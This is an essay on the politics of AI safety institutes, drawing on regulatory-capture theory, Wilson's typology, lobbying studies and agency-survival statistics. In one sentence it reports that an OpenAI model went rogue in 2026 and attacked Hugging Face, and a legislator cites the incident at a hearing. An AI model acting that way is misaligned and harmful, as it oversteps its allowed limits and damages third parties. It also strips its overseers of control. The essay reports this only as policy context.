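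Callander's two remedies take the second route and raise *P*. The first is to give authority to an independent agency, which legislators under pressure from industry would find hard to overrule. Ideally the agency would be new and dedicated to AI, because an existing one may be easier to capture. Otherwise, the legislature should at least decide in advance which agency is in charge, so that companies cannot look for the friendliest one. The second is to keep the ingredients of political power in separate firms, for example by keeping the part of the industry with the most money apart from the part with the most jobs and the most popular message.

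An AI safety institute affects the other side of the inequality. Callander accepts that regulators could safely wait if they could learn about harms in a laboratory, but thinks such learning is limited in practice. Institutes try to expand it by testing models before release. If the tests are good, they lower *L* because the government can discover a dangerous ability before millions of people use it.

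Events since Callander wrote in November 2024 support part of his argument. The industry's spending has grown as he predicted, and the industry has used it to oppose state laws. But in his account, an industry's power also depends on how many votes it can influence, where those votes are, and how sympathetic the public is. Public sympathy seems to have declined as the industry grew, because it built data centres near people who did not want them. Market growth can therefore create political opponents for an industry as well as resources.

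The industry has also split, with Anthropic on one side and the backers of Leading the Future on the other. Callander considers political division the best outcome for policymakers, because no single lobby can then overwhelm them and rival firms reveal useful information as they argue. He expected that the government might have to create this division, but it happened without government intervention. Both sides might still unite against a law that threatened them all.

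Policymakers have been learning, too. When OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the incident underlined the urgency of the US institute's mission. Three states have passed laws, and the bills before Congress are much stronger than anything that existed in 2023. None of those bills has become law, which could mean that the industry is already strong enough to stop them or only that Congress is slow. A vote on a bill that most of the industry opposes would be a better test of the industry's strength.

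### Influence that elections do not show

Campaign spending is only one way for an industry to influence policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how companies affect American policy. The table shows the four methods the experts mentioned most often.

| Method | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
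|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering discussion towards or away from particular problems, and setting default standards and measures | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, meetings and testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing which research and researchers get attention | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what to reveal to the government | 9 |

The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised some goals. Wei and colleagues call an outcome capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it, which excludes good policies that a company persuades the government to adopt and bad decisions that the government makes unaided.

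The counts measure how many experts mentioned a method, not how well it works. None of the interviewees came from industry, and people who did might have described the same meetings as useful technical advice. The study also predates the two AI super PAC networks. Still, agenda-setting and information management are especially relevant to an institute without legal powers, because it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for much of what it knows about them. A company could therefore influence the institute's work without spending anything on an election.

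Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and funding research independently of industry. An institute with its own scientists is one way to do this. They also list an agency's lack of money among the possible results of capture. To apply this to the US institute, one would have to show that companies helped to keep its budget flat. OpenAI's request for more money for the institute is evidence against this.

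### How AI policy becomes partisan

If AI oversight became one party's cause, an institute's survival could depend on who won the last election. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined four debates on AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early support for AI regulation crossed party lines, even for some of the more controversial kinds.

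Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. Early supporters of AI laws had some choice over the policy area. For example, they could present a bill as a matter of insurance pricing instead of racial justice, on which the parties already had fixed positions. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping". It became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from general principles to stronger rules.

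The evidence is stronger for early cooperation than for its later decline. Only about 2% of the legislators surveyed responded, although the respondents were fairly representative of the whole group. All four debates ended in a law, which may make cooperation look easier than it was. The survey and the cases cover the years up to 2022, so the claim that cooperation later declined rests on other evidence.

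In 2026 the division in Congress depended on the subject. Newsweek rated members from one (sceptical of AI) to five (enthusiastic). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh, but on AI policy as a whole the results were mixed within both parties.

The US institute has important Republican supporters. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he fully supported increasing the institute's authorised funding. Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute would need. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the institute publish its evaluations again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

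All three supported testing or research, the mildest kind of oversight. Jacobson and colleagues' account suggests that a power to block releases would be more likely to divide the parties, because it raises the old question of how far government should control business.

### The politics at three dates

How well groups are organised changes faster than what they stand to gain or lose, so the classification should be dated. The table concerns whether the US government should impose binding duties on frontier developers.

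| Date | Against or wary | In favour | Closest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Established technology companies, with frontier developers newly arrived | Officials acting for an unorganised public, and some advocacy groups | Entrepreneurial |
| 2025 | Record lobbying, and a large campaign fund from August | Advocacy groups and some state legislators, with Public First only starting | Entrepreneurial |
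| Late 2026 | Leading the Future and many companies, though OpenAI now asks for some mandatory rules | Public First, advocacy groups, state legislators and Anthropic | Between entrepreneurial and interest-group |

Industry was already the much better organised side in 2023. The number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% that year, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. But the institutes founded that autumn asked for voluntary cooperation, so companies had little reason to fight them. The early period was entrepreneurial politics with much less industry resistance than Wilson would have expected.

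The best evidence of a move towards interest-group politics is that supporters of oversight now have a lasting organisation, Public First. It has donors, a committee for each party and enough money to spend $15 million on one primary. Politicians who want strict rules can expect help as well as attacks, and both networks can return in 2028. State legislators also now have laws to defend.

The people who would benefit from safer models have not organised. Much of the money for stricter rules comes from one developer, Anthropic, so the contest looks partly like a dispute between companies. If Anthropic withdrew its support, Public First would lose significant backing, and no mass membership is known to be ready to replace it. Regular lobbying also remains heavily weighted towards business. Company lobbyists may have more effect in committee meetings about a bill's wording, which attract far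 less attention than primary elections.

Voluntary testing has a different pattern. Developers, safety groups and Republican committee members have all supported more money for the US institute, and no organised group appears to have campaigned against it. In Cameron's version of the typology, client politics means that only a policy's supporters are organised, so funding the institute counts as client politics. Under Wilson's version, it could be either majoritarian or client politics.

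### Beneficiaries or entrepreneurs?

Whether the politics has moved from one of Wilson's four kinds to another depends partly on how to count advocacy groups funded by donations. They have offices, staff and a programme, and some can reward or punish politicians, so Cameron would probably call them organised. But the public did not create most of these groups, does not pay for them and cannot dismiss their leaders. In this they resemble Ralph Nader in the fight over car safety.

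A group's funding can help show whether its beneficiaries have organised. If it lives on many small subscriptions, it has persuaded them to do so. A group that depends on one wealthy donor is closer to the case of Howard Hughes and his late-night westerns, which benefited others only for as long as he was interested. Such a donor can sustain a policy entrepreneur for years without turning the public into an organised group.

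Anthropic fits neither description well. It may want safer AI for the same reasons as everyone else, but it may also gain if the law makes its rivals bear costs that it already accepts. Both motives lead to the same donation, so the donation cannot show which matters more. A better test would be whether Anthropic and the groups it funds would support a rule that protected the public but cost Anthropic more than its competitors. If they did, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation.

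Until there is evidence of that kind, it seems best to treat donor-funded safety groups as entrepreneurs with unusually good resources, and state legislators as organised beneficiaries when pre-emption is at stake. The record for binding oversight could then read as follows. *Decision: to give a federal body power over model releases, as of December 2026. Cell by stakes: entrepreneurial politics. Cell by organisation: between entrepreneurial and interest-group politics. Evidence: two rival campaign networks, one with significant backing from a developer, and no organised mass membership. Change to interest-group politics if unions or a membership organisation put permanent staff on the issue, or if the safety groups keep up their lobbying after losing their largest donor. Change back to entrepreneurial politics if the developers unite against a bill and Public First loses its funding.*

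## What Wilson and later writers predict once the founders leave

The people who get a new agency created rarely stay to look after it. Campaigners move to other causes, ministers change jobs, and the legislators who sponsored the bill turn to other bills. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about what happens next. Some expected the agency to gradually come to serve the industry. Wilson thought this happened to some agencies and named several things that could prevent it. Others have described how an agency can recover, or how its founders can protect it in advance.

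### How an agency declines

The usual account has five steps, which the boiler laboratory can illustrate. Suppose the legislature sets up the laboratory in response to a television programme about a poisoned family and makes the four manufacturers pay for it.

Public attention fades first. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 article on environmental politics. Experts know about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm and a burst of enthusiasm for solving it quickly. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive or would require them to give something up, and many become discouraged or bored. Another issue takes over the news, and the old one gets only occasional attention from then on. In *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, Cameron writes that opponents' main tactic after a shocking event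 is to delay, by asking for more study and waiting for the public to lose interest.

The coalition then disperses. The boiler campaigners have won, so they find it harder to ask supporters for time and money. Paul Quirk, a former student of Wilson's, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that Wilson studied this kind of group. Civil rights and environmental organisations recruit members by offering them a cause, and the need to keep those members limits the strategies their leaders can choose. It is harder to recruit members over a laboratory's annual budget than over a new scandal.

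The manufacturers remain after the founders leave. Each still pays £8 million a year, so lobbying can still be worth £200,000 a year to them after the vote. They can now ask for a lower fee, an easier test or a sympathetic director instead of having to defeat a law, and few people outside the industry will notice.

Meanwhile, the laboratory needs information that only the manufacturers have, such as the details of their designs, the faults customers have reported and the cost of a repair. Shapiro (2012) argues in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* that this dependence can produce capture even when officials want to protect the public. If nearly all the evidence an agency sees comes from the industry, its officials are more likely to adopt the industry's preferred policies, even if nobody bribes or threatens them.

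Finally, officials who expect to spend their working lives in the agency (Wilson called them *careerists*) come to outnumber its first enthusiasts. Downs described a similar change in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He thought that zealots and advocates usually start a new bureau and that ambitious "climbers" join while it is growing. When growth slows, the climbers leave or lose hope, and the bureau fills with "conservers", who mainly want to keep what they have.

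Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, give a more precise reason why committed people might leave. In their mathematical model, some officials care about policy and others do not. Learning the work takes effort, and the expertise is of little use in other jobs. The indifferent officials have no reason to make that effort because they don't value influence over policy. The committed ones will make it, and will stay, if the legislature gives them enough discretion to use what they have learned. In this model, if legislators take that discretion away, the experts leave and the indifferent officials stay.

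The assumption about other jobs doesn't fit AI testers well, because a frontier developer would pay well for their expertise. This probably makes discretion more important for an AI safety institute, since influence and interesting work have to make up for a lower salary. It also makes resignations hard to interpret, because a tester may leave either because the work no longer matters or because a company has offered to double her pay.

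Any of the five steps can fail to happen. For example, a second poisoning may revive public attention, or the campaigners may find a patient donor. Carpenter and Moss compare hasty claims of capture to convicting a son of his father's murder because the neighbours heard them arguing. The argument is only a reason to investigate him. Likewise, an analyst who sees a friendly relationship between an agency and an industry should look for evidence of the earlier steps before claiming capture.

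### What Wilson claimed

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson described an agency created through entrepreneurial politics as precarious, because its allies may lose interest once they have won and because it depends on its former opponents for much of its information. But he did not think every such agency would end up serving the industry.

Wilson gave part of the reason in his 1980 chapter, where he wrote that entrepreneurial politics depends heavily on third parties such as journalists, congressional staff and the heads of voluntary associations. If these people keep watching an agency after the public loses interest, the industry is not the only group influencing it. Wilson's writings suggest four forces that can prevent capture. The last column of the table applies them to a voluntary AI institute, which he never considered.

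| Force | How it protects an agency | What it needs in order to work on an AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog groups | They live on grants and donations, so they can follow an agency for years without recruiting everyone it protects | Published findings, or access to people who know them |
| Courts | Outsiders can challenge a decision that favours the industry | A legal duty that the institute has failed to carry out |
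| The press | Officials fear a scandal more than most other things | Failures that a reporter can discover and explain |
| Professional norms | Staff want the respect of specialists elsewhere | Staff who belong to an outside profession and can show it their work |

Courts help the least, because an institute without legal powers makes few decisions that anyone could challenge. Nobody has a right to appeal its decision not to test a model, for example. The other three forces depend largely on publication. A watchdog group that cannot see the test results can only complain about secrecy, and a tester who cannot publish is less able to earn the respect of outside researchers. An institute that stops publishing therefore weakens several protections, whatever its reasons.

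The protections seem to have grown stronger during Wilson's career. Political scientists used to speak of "iron triangles", closed alliances of an agency, an interest group and a legislative committee. In The Regulatory Review, DiIulio quotes a later edition of the textbook he wrote with Wilson, which found that these had become much less common. Courts had made it easier for outsiders to intervene, and agencies now faced "not a loyal collection of allies, but a fiercely competitive collection of critics". This describes large American regulators with many interested parties, whereas a small testing body may have few critics who understand its work.

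Wilson also warned that groups other than the regulated industry may try to capture an agency. In a passage from the 1980 book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he wrote that if airlines try to capture the Civil Aeronautics Board, it makes sense to expect professors to try to capture the National Science Foundation and teachers the Department of Education. A checklist that covered only developers would miss the possibility that an AI institute might come to serve the researchers who receive its grants, the companies that sell testing services or the advocacy groups that supply its recruits.

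Wilson had little faith in plans to redesign an agency from the top. DiIulio reports that in *The Investigators* (1978), a study of two federal law enforcement agencies, Wilson denied that leaders could simply choose what an agency does in response to public demands. DeLong notes that in the 1980 case studies, an agency's early history could affect its development years later. The first tasks founders set and the first people they hire may therefore give them some influence after they leave.

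Quirk finds it remarkable that Wilson's typology ignores whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives. He argues that when the parties are polarised, nothing is more important to know about an issue, and he would add this dimension to Wilson's table. The omission also matters for agencies, because an agency tied to one party can lose most of its supporters in a single election, whereas in the five-step account they drift away over years.

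### Whether decline is inevitable

The best-known argument that it is comes from the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes four phases in the life of an American commission. During *gestation*, which may last for decades, reformers campaign for a statute and win one that is usually a compromise. In its *youth*, the commission has a crusading spirit but little experience, and it faces a well-prepared industry while its own supporters lose interest. In *maturity*, it settles into routine and starts to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. In *old age*, it mainly protects the industry's existing position and struggles to get money from a legislature that has forgotten why the commission exists. A scandal may eventually start the process again.

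According to Carpenter and Moss, Olney's 1892 letter about the railway commission inspired some of this. The phases match the intuition that institutions age as people do, but Bernstein does not specify how long each should last. A commission that is still vigorous after thirty years might therefore refute the theory, or it might only have had a long youth phase.

Downs agreed that bureaus become more cautious as they age, but he drew a different conclusion about their survival. A new bureau is in danger until it is large enough, and useful enough to outsiders, to pass what he called its initial survival threshold. After that, it becomes harder to abolish each year, partly because its officials work harder to preserve it and partly because more people depend on its services. His account allows for an old bureau that is secure and achieves very little. A three-year-old AI institute would still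 be in danger unless it had already gained users who would miss it.

Paul Sabatier, another American political scientist, thought Bernstein had overlooked that officials can try to prevent an agency's decline by keeping its supporters involved or recruiting new ones. In a 1975 article on "clientele capture", he used case studies to examine when agencies make this effort and when their supporters can keep monitoring policy after public concern has declined. In the late 1960s, for example, the US federal air pollution agency encouraged citizens' groups to take part in hearings on local air quality. Groups that had learned how the standards worked were better able to notice when officials failed to enforce them.

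An AI institute could do something similar by training outside researchers, inviting consumer and safety groups to comment on its test methods and publishing results in a form they could use. But American law restricts the use of public money to lobby Congress, and a legislator who dislikes the institute may describe its outreach as lobbying.

Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, explains both decline and recovery by looking at the legislature. In what he calls the political cycles model, an agency will serve an unorganised public as long as the issue affects how people vote. When it stops affecting their votes, the industry becomes the only group rewarding politicians, and policy shifts in its favour. But an agency that has served an industry for years can return to protecting the public if voters take up the issue again.

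A simplified version, using symbols that are not Weingast's, shows how the cycle works. Let *N* be the number of voters a legislator represents, *s* the share who will choose a candidate on this issue, and *r* the number of votes that the industry's money and support are worth. The legislator sides with the public when

**s × N > r**

Suppose a legislator represents 70,000 voters and the boiler manufacturers' support is worth 500 votes. All the figures here are invented.

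| Time | Share of voters who decide on boiler safety (*s*) | Votes at stake (*s* × *N*) | Legislator sides with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the television programme | 3% | 2,100 | The public |
| Three years later | 0.5% | 350 | The manufacturers |
| After a second poisoning | 2% | 1,400 | The public |

In this example, the manufacturers win in the third year without becoming any stronger, and the laboratory's staff need not have changed at all.

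Weingast tested his political cycles model against two rivals. The life cycle view predicts decline without recovery. The "cartel-by-design" view, which is close to Stigler's, is that industries design agencies for their own benefit from the start. He argued that an agency has to spend more to serve an unorganised group than an organised industry, so Congress's intentions should be visible in the budget. He examined five areas of regulation: consumer products, safety at work, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. His model fitted best in all of them except food and drugs, where none of the three did well.

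He called these results tentative. Some of the budget series were very short, with three years of figures for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, too few to show a full cycle of decline and recovery. Budgets can also grow for unrelated reasons, such as a heavier workload. The study's most useful idea for AI institutes is its method of deciding in advance what each theory predicts about the budget and then checking the figures.

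In a later article, *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, Weingast (1981) argued that an agency's policy stays stable through a combination of low or occasional interest from the president, clear court precedents, and a steady balance of public opinion and interest groups. An institute that depends on presidential instructions is unlikely to meet the first condition, since its tasks can change whenever the president takes an interest in them.

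The article also explains why a quiet legislature may still be in control. Members of Congress rarely study an agency's decisions and judge it mostly by how their constituents react. If nobody complains, they see no need for a hearing. Weingast cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who advised agencies seeking money to serve their clientele, expand it and show individual constituencies what they gain. This is good advice for survival, but it could lead to client politics if an agency's only attentive constituents are companies.

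### What can make an agency last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms after they pass. Politicians who take away an industry's privileges can always restore them later, and the industry will keep asking them to. Patashnik found that reforms last when they change the politics around them, by breaking up the institutions through which the old interests got their way and by leading companies and individuals to make investments that they would lose if the reform failed.

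The Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the congressional committees and the lobbyists in place, and new loopholes soon began to appear. Airline deregulation lasted longer, because Congress closed the board that had protected the established carriers and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around free competition.

Investment can turn opponents into defenders. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Kip Viscusi on American limits for cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. Once the large firms had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes. Viscusi thought they had come to value the rule because it kept out newcomers, who would have to buy the same equipment. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of passing any new law could each explain the firms' behavior equally well. Any of these causes would help a rule survive, but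 only the one Viscusi proposed involves capture.

Wansley (2019), in *Virtuous Capture*, recommends creating such interests deliberately. He argues that when powerful groups block a justified regulation, its supporters may do better to pass a law that creates new groups, or changes the incentives of existing ones, so that someone will profit from the regulation in the long run. Those who profit would then have a reason to defend it after the founders leave.

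Cameron gives similar advice under the name "judo politics". If a skilful reformer would lose with the groups as they are now, they look for a way to change who is organised on each side. Cameron cites Roosevelt's payroll tax for Social Security as one example of a policy that did this after it passed, because it gave every contributor a claim to defend.

Unlike the payroll tax, which created defenders, the premiums in Congress's 1988 attempt to expand health insurance for the elderly created opponents. Officials, congressional staff and a large association of retired people devised the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act to fix what they saw as a flaw in the system. The people it would insure had not asked for it, and richer pensioners would have had to pay higher premiums to cover poorer ones. According to Cameron, the opposition was small at first but became intense after the Act passed,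 and Congress repealed it. The case suggests that founders who design a programme among experts should not assume that its beneficiaries will defend it.

The table applies these conditions to an AI institute.

| Condition for lasting | What it would require of an AI institute |
|---|---|
| The public keeps voting on the issue (Weingast) | An organisation with members in many constituencies that raises AI testing at elections |
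| The agency builds its own supporters (Sabatier) | Regular publication, and outside groups with the skill to use and criticise the results |
| New investments depend on the policy (Patashnik, Wansley) | Companies or public bodies, such as insurers and hospitals, that base their decisions on the institute's tests |
| Old opponents lose their usual routes (Patashnik) | A statute that gives one body the task, so that developers cannot take it to a friendlier agency |
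| Those who pay acquire a claim (Cameron) | A fee on developers that gives each one a right to testing within a fixed time |

The last two conditions are the easiest to write into law, but both have drawbacks. A statute protects the task only as long as someone funds it. Charging developers a fee would give them a reason to defend the institute, as contributions gave workers a reason to defend Social Security. But the institute is meant to examine developers, not to protect them as Social Security was meant to protect workers. Developers would defend its speed and helpfulness, and might not mind if it became less critical.

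New investments raise a similar problem, because investors' interest in good tests depends on how they earn their money. An insurer that pays for accidents loses money if the tests are wrong, so it has a reason to want a rigorous institute. An auditor who charges developers for each assessment can profit whether or not the tests find anything. Both would lobby to keep the testing programme, but only the insurer has a direct interest in its quality. Wansley's strategy therefore seems to work best when the new group profits only if the public is safer.

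A lasting coalition also needs different kinds of support. Cameron points out that business groups have money and organise cheaply but have few votes. Mass-membership groups have votes, but they are expensive to organise and usually short of money. An institute backed only by developers may do well in a quiet budget negotiation but badly in an election when voters are angry with AI companies.

### A checklist of predictions

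Almost every agency has a bad year, so theories of decline are easy to confirm by accident. The checklist below distinguishes four possible outcomes and gives a sign of each that an outsider could observe, along with the result that would count against the theory. The predictions come from the writers discussed above, who wrote about other agencies, so applying their ideas to AI testing is an inference.

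*Termination* is the legal or practical end of the agency. *Neglect* means it survives without the money, staff, leadership or access it needs to do its task. A *change of purpose* means it survives by taking on a different task from the one it was founded for.

| Outcome | When the theory predicts it | Sign to look for | Result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | A hostile government takes office while the agency is young, has no statute and has few organised users | An order or law that closes it, or the transfer of all its staff and tasks | It survives two such governments with its task and budget intact |
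| Neglect | Public attention falls and no organised group needs the work | The budget falls after inflation for two years, or senior posts stay vacant for more than six months | Money and staff grow for several years without public attention or organised support |
| Capture | Developers are the main source of its information and support, and outsiders cannot see its results | It publishes fewer critical findings, and new access terms let developers delay or veto publication | It keeps publishing findings that developers dislike, and keeps its access, while few outsiders are watching |
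| Change of purpose | Another task has stronger organised or political backing | A new stated mission, followed by a shift of staff and money | It turns down a well-supported new task and still keeps its funding |

The prediction about termination is the weakest. Stigler's theory has difficulty explaining why regulation begins or ends, and ProMarket (2021) concludes that there is still no good theory of either. Agencies do close: *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) cites two studies that found more than trivial rates of termination. According to the University of Vermont's summary of Wilson's 1975 essay, the legislative hurdles that make an agency hard to create also protect it from later change. The risk should therefore be greatest for an institute that ministers or a president created without legislation, because its opponents may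 not need legislation to close it.

Budgets and vacancies are the best evidence of neglect because governments usually publish them and they are hard to disguise for long. But an institute with a steady budget can still fall behind if the number and complexity of models grow faster than its staff. Recording the share of major released models it has tested helps show this. Neglect can also be deliberate. Shapiro lists cutting an agency's funds and appointing administrators hostile to its mission among the ways business interests get weaker regulation. Budget figures don't show whether opponents arranged a cut or nobody was paying attention, so identifying the cause requires other evidence, such as records of who asked for the cut. Croley adds that Congress can reward an agency as well as punish it, so a sudden budget increase also needs an explanation.

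Capture is the hardest outcome to establish. Shapiro proposes that critics may presume capture if an agency consistently adopts the policies the industry favours, and that the agency should then have a chance to show that it could not have done better for the public. A voluntary institute adopts few policies, so critics have to look instead at its choice of tests, the findings it publishes and its terms of access. All three can change for innocent reasons. For example, an institute might withhold a finding that would help someone build a weapon. The evidence of capture would be more convincing if the institute also withheld embarrassing findings that posed no security risk.

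Capture is also a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry has reduced the regulation's benefit but not eliminated it. An institute that softened some findings could still prevent accidents. Evidence of weak capture would be a reason to reform the institute, perhaps by requiring it to publish its findings, but not necessarily to close it.

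Wilson's work applies most directly to changes in an agency's purpose. davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed *Bureaucracy* on the forum LessWrong, thinks its real argument is that agencies want to keep doing what they already do, though politicians often assume they will accept any task that comes with money. The staff of the Social Security Administration had been proud of sending pensions on time. When Congress also asked them to decide who was disabled enough for a benefit, they missed deadlines and morale collapsed. The Federal Bureau of Investigation did not want money for drug investigations, and the Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

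If Wilson was right, a new mission statement alone will not change an institute's work. The original staff will try to keep running their old tests and describe them as part of the new mission, and the work will really change only as people resign and new ones are hired. An institute that smoothly took up a very different task with the same staff would be evidence against his view. A new name or stated mission is therefore only a reason to look further, and the share of staff working on each task is better evidence of change.

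An agency's task can also change when it is given a second one. Shapiro describes how the American agency responsible for offshore oil had to both promote drilling and ensure that it was safe. Strict safety rules would have slowed the drilling, which discouraged the agency from enforcing them before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. An institute that had to help its country's AI companies compete, as well as test their models, would face a similar conflict. It might continue testing but write less critical reports, so an analyst should record both a change of purpose and a possible cause of capture.

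Under entrepreneurial politics, an agency's likely danger is neglect once attention fades, and capture may follow if only the industry stays involved. Under client politics, an agency should keep its money as long as it remains useful to its clients, so a healthy budget is weak evidence that it serves the public. An agency's fortunes should follow public opinion under majoritarian politics and the balance between rival groups under interest-group politics.

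An analyst should measure public attention and the organisation of supporters separately from how the agency fares, and preferably beforehand. Otherwise, the analyst may infer the level of attention from the agency's budget, and the cycle theory will appear to explain both cuts and increases. Independent measures include counts of news stories, surveys of the issues that decide votes, and registers of lobbyists. If these show low attention and no organised support for several years while the institute's budget grows and it keeps publishing uncomfortable findings, the theory of decline has failed in that case.

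## What happened to earlier agencies

Government agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. In the largest American count, 59% of the agencies set up after the Second World War no longer existed by the end of 1997. The chance of closure in any one year was small, though, and depended heavily on who held power and whether the agency had a basis in statute.

### How a yearly risk adds up

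Researchers who study closures use *survival analysis*, a set of methods that medical researchers also use to follow patients. Its basic measure is the *hazard*: the chance that an agency still open at the start of a year closes during it. If the hazard *h* stays the same every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

**S = (1 − h)ᵗ**

If 100 agencies face a hazard of 3% a year, three close in the first year and 3% of the remaining 97 close in the second. After ten years about 74 remain (100 × 0.97¹⁰), rather than 70, because the 3% applies to a smaller group each year.

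### American agencies

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the US government's official handbook to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a total of 6,550 years, so on average about 3.8% ended each year. At that rate, 68% of agencies would survive for ten years.

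An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 agencies closed in half a century. Lewis explains that Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or in 1973, so he missed every agency that was created and closed between those dates.

An agency counts as terminated in these figures if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The government rarely gives up a terminated agency's work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created a new board to carry out its remaining tasks. In 1995 Republicans tried to close three science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, the National Biological Service moved into the Geological Survey, and the Geological Survey carried on as before.

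Lewis then estimated what raises or lowers the hazard using a Cox model, which compares agencies in different circumstances without assuming anything about how the risk changes with age. The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to protect it. Lewis estimated a total increase of 236% when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Having a separate line in the budget, his main measure of size, made no clear difference.

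The table applies these estimates to an invented agency whose hazard is 3% if it has a statute and no special political trouble. It assumes that the effects multiply, as they do in a Cox model.

| Origin | Political situation | Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | No special trouble | 3% | 89% |
| Statute | Unfriendly president | 5% | 81% |
| Statute | Complete change of party control | 10% | 66% |
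| Executive action | No special trouble | 6% | 78% |
| Executive action | Complete change of party control | 20% | 41% |

An agency with a statute will probably survive even a very hostile presidential term. An agency without a statute is more likely to close than survive if its opponents are in full control. But Lewis excluded advisory commissions and research institutions, so his numbers are only a rough guide for a body that tests and studies AI models.

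### Whether age protects an agency

Downs argued that bureaus become harder to abolish as they age, which implies that the risk of abolition is highest at the start and then falls. Theories of agency design imply the opposite. A new agency's founders are still in power, so it should be safest at first and become more vulnerable as their coalition breaks up.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) tested both ideas on a revised version of the same data. They dropped temporary agencies and a few others, leaving 398, of which 227 (57%) had ended by 1997. Neither idea fitted. An agency's risk of ending started low, rose for some years and then fell. The timing of the peak is less certain. The abstract puts it at year five and the conclusion at year twelve, and the year-by-year estimates cannot separate year two from year five. On any of these figures, a three-year-old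 agency is not yet past the period of high risk.

They explain the pattern by how politicians learn. Agencies rarely make the news, and when they do it is usually because something has gone wrong. A politician therefore learns about an agency from occasional failures. Closing it is expensive and practically irreversible, so it can be worth waiting to see whether a failure was a one-off. In simplified form, with symbols that are not theirs, the politician closes the agency when

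**B > C + W**

A minister closes an agency when closure seems to be worth more than its cost plus the value of waiting for more information. Suppose closing a boiler laboratory would cost £4 million and waiting is worth £2 million, so the minister will act only if she thinks closure is worth more than £6 million. After the laboratory misses one dangerous leak, she puts the value of closure at £5 million and keeps the laboratory open. After a second missed leak, she raises her estimate to £9 million and closes it. On this account, new agencies are fairly safe because they have not yet had time to fail often enough, and old ones are fairly safe because most of the bad agencies have already been closed.

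The model also implies that a shortage of money can keep an agency open, although politicians often cite savings as a reason to close one. The costs of severance pay, transfers and deals with reluctant legislators come at once, while any savings come later. A minister short of funds might count each pound of closing costs double. Then *C* is £8 million, and the laboratory survives its second failure. Hazel O'Leary made a similar argument to Congress in 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, which she led. She said that most of its programmes would continue elsewhere, so abolition would save little and raise costs in the short term.

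As predicted, agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. But this relationship weakened when Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies created each year. Governments with money to spend may create large new agencies that absorb small old ones. The researchers also did not check whether closures tend to follow scandals, which would more directly test the idea that politicians learn from failures.

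### Programmes as well as agencies

An agency can survive while its programmes end. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed the federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Terminations, restructurings and large changes in funding were common. Congress was most likely to end, change or cut a programme when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had enacted the programme. This fits Lewis's result for agencies and suggests that a change in power also affects budgets, where an observer would look for neglect.

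### British agencies

A British government usually controls Parliament, so a new government should find it easy to close its predecessor's agencies. Two studies tested this on different kinds of body and reached different conclusions.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, used survival models to study executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These are units within departments that deliver services, such as Companies House, which keeps the register of British companies. The first three began work in 1988, and the number rose to a peak of about 140, according to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back?*

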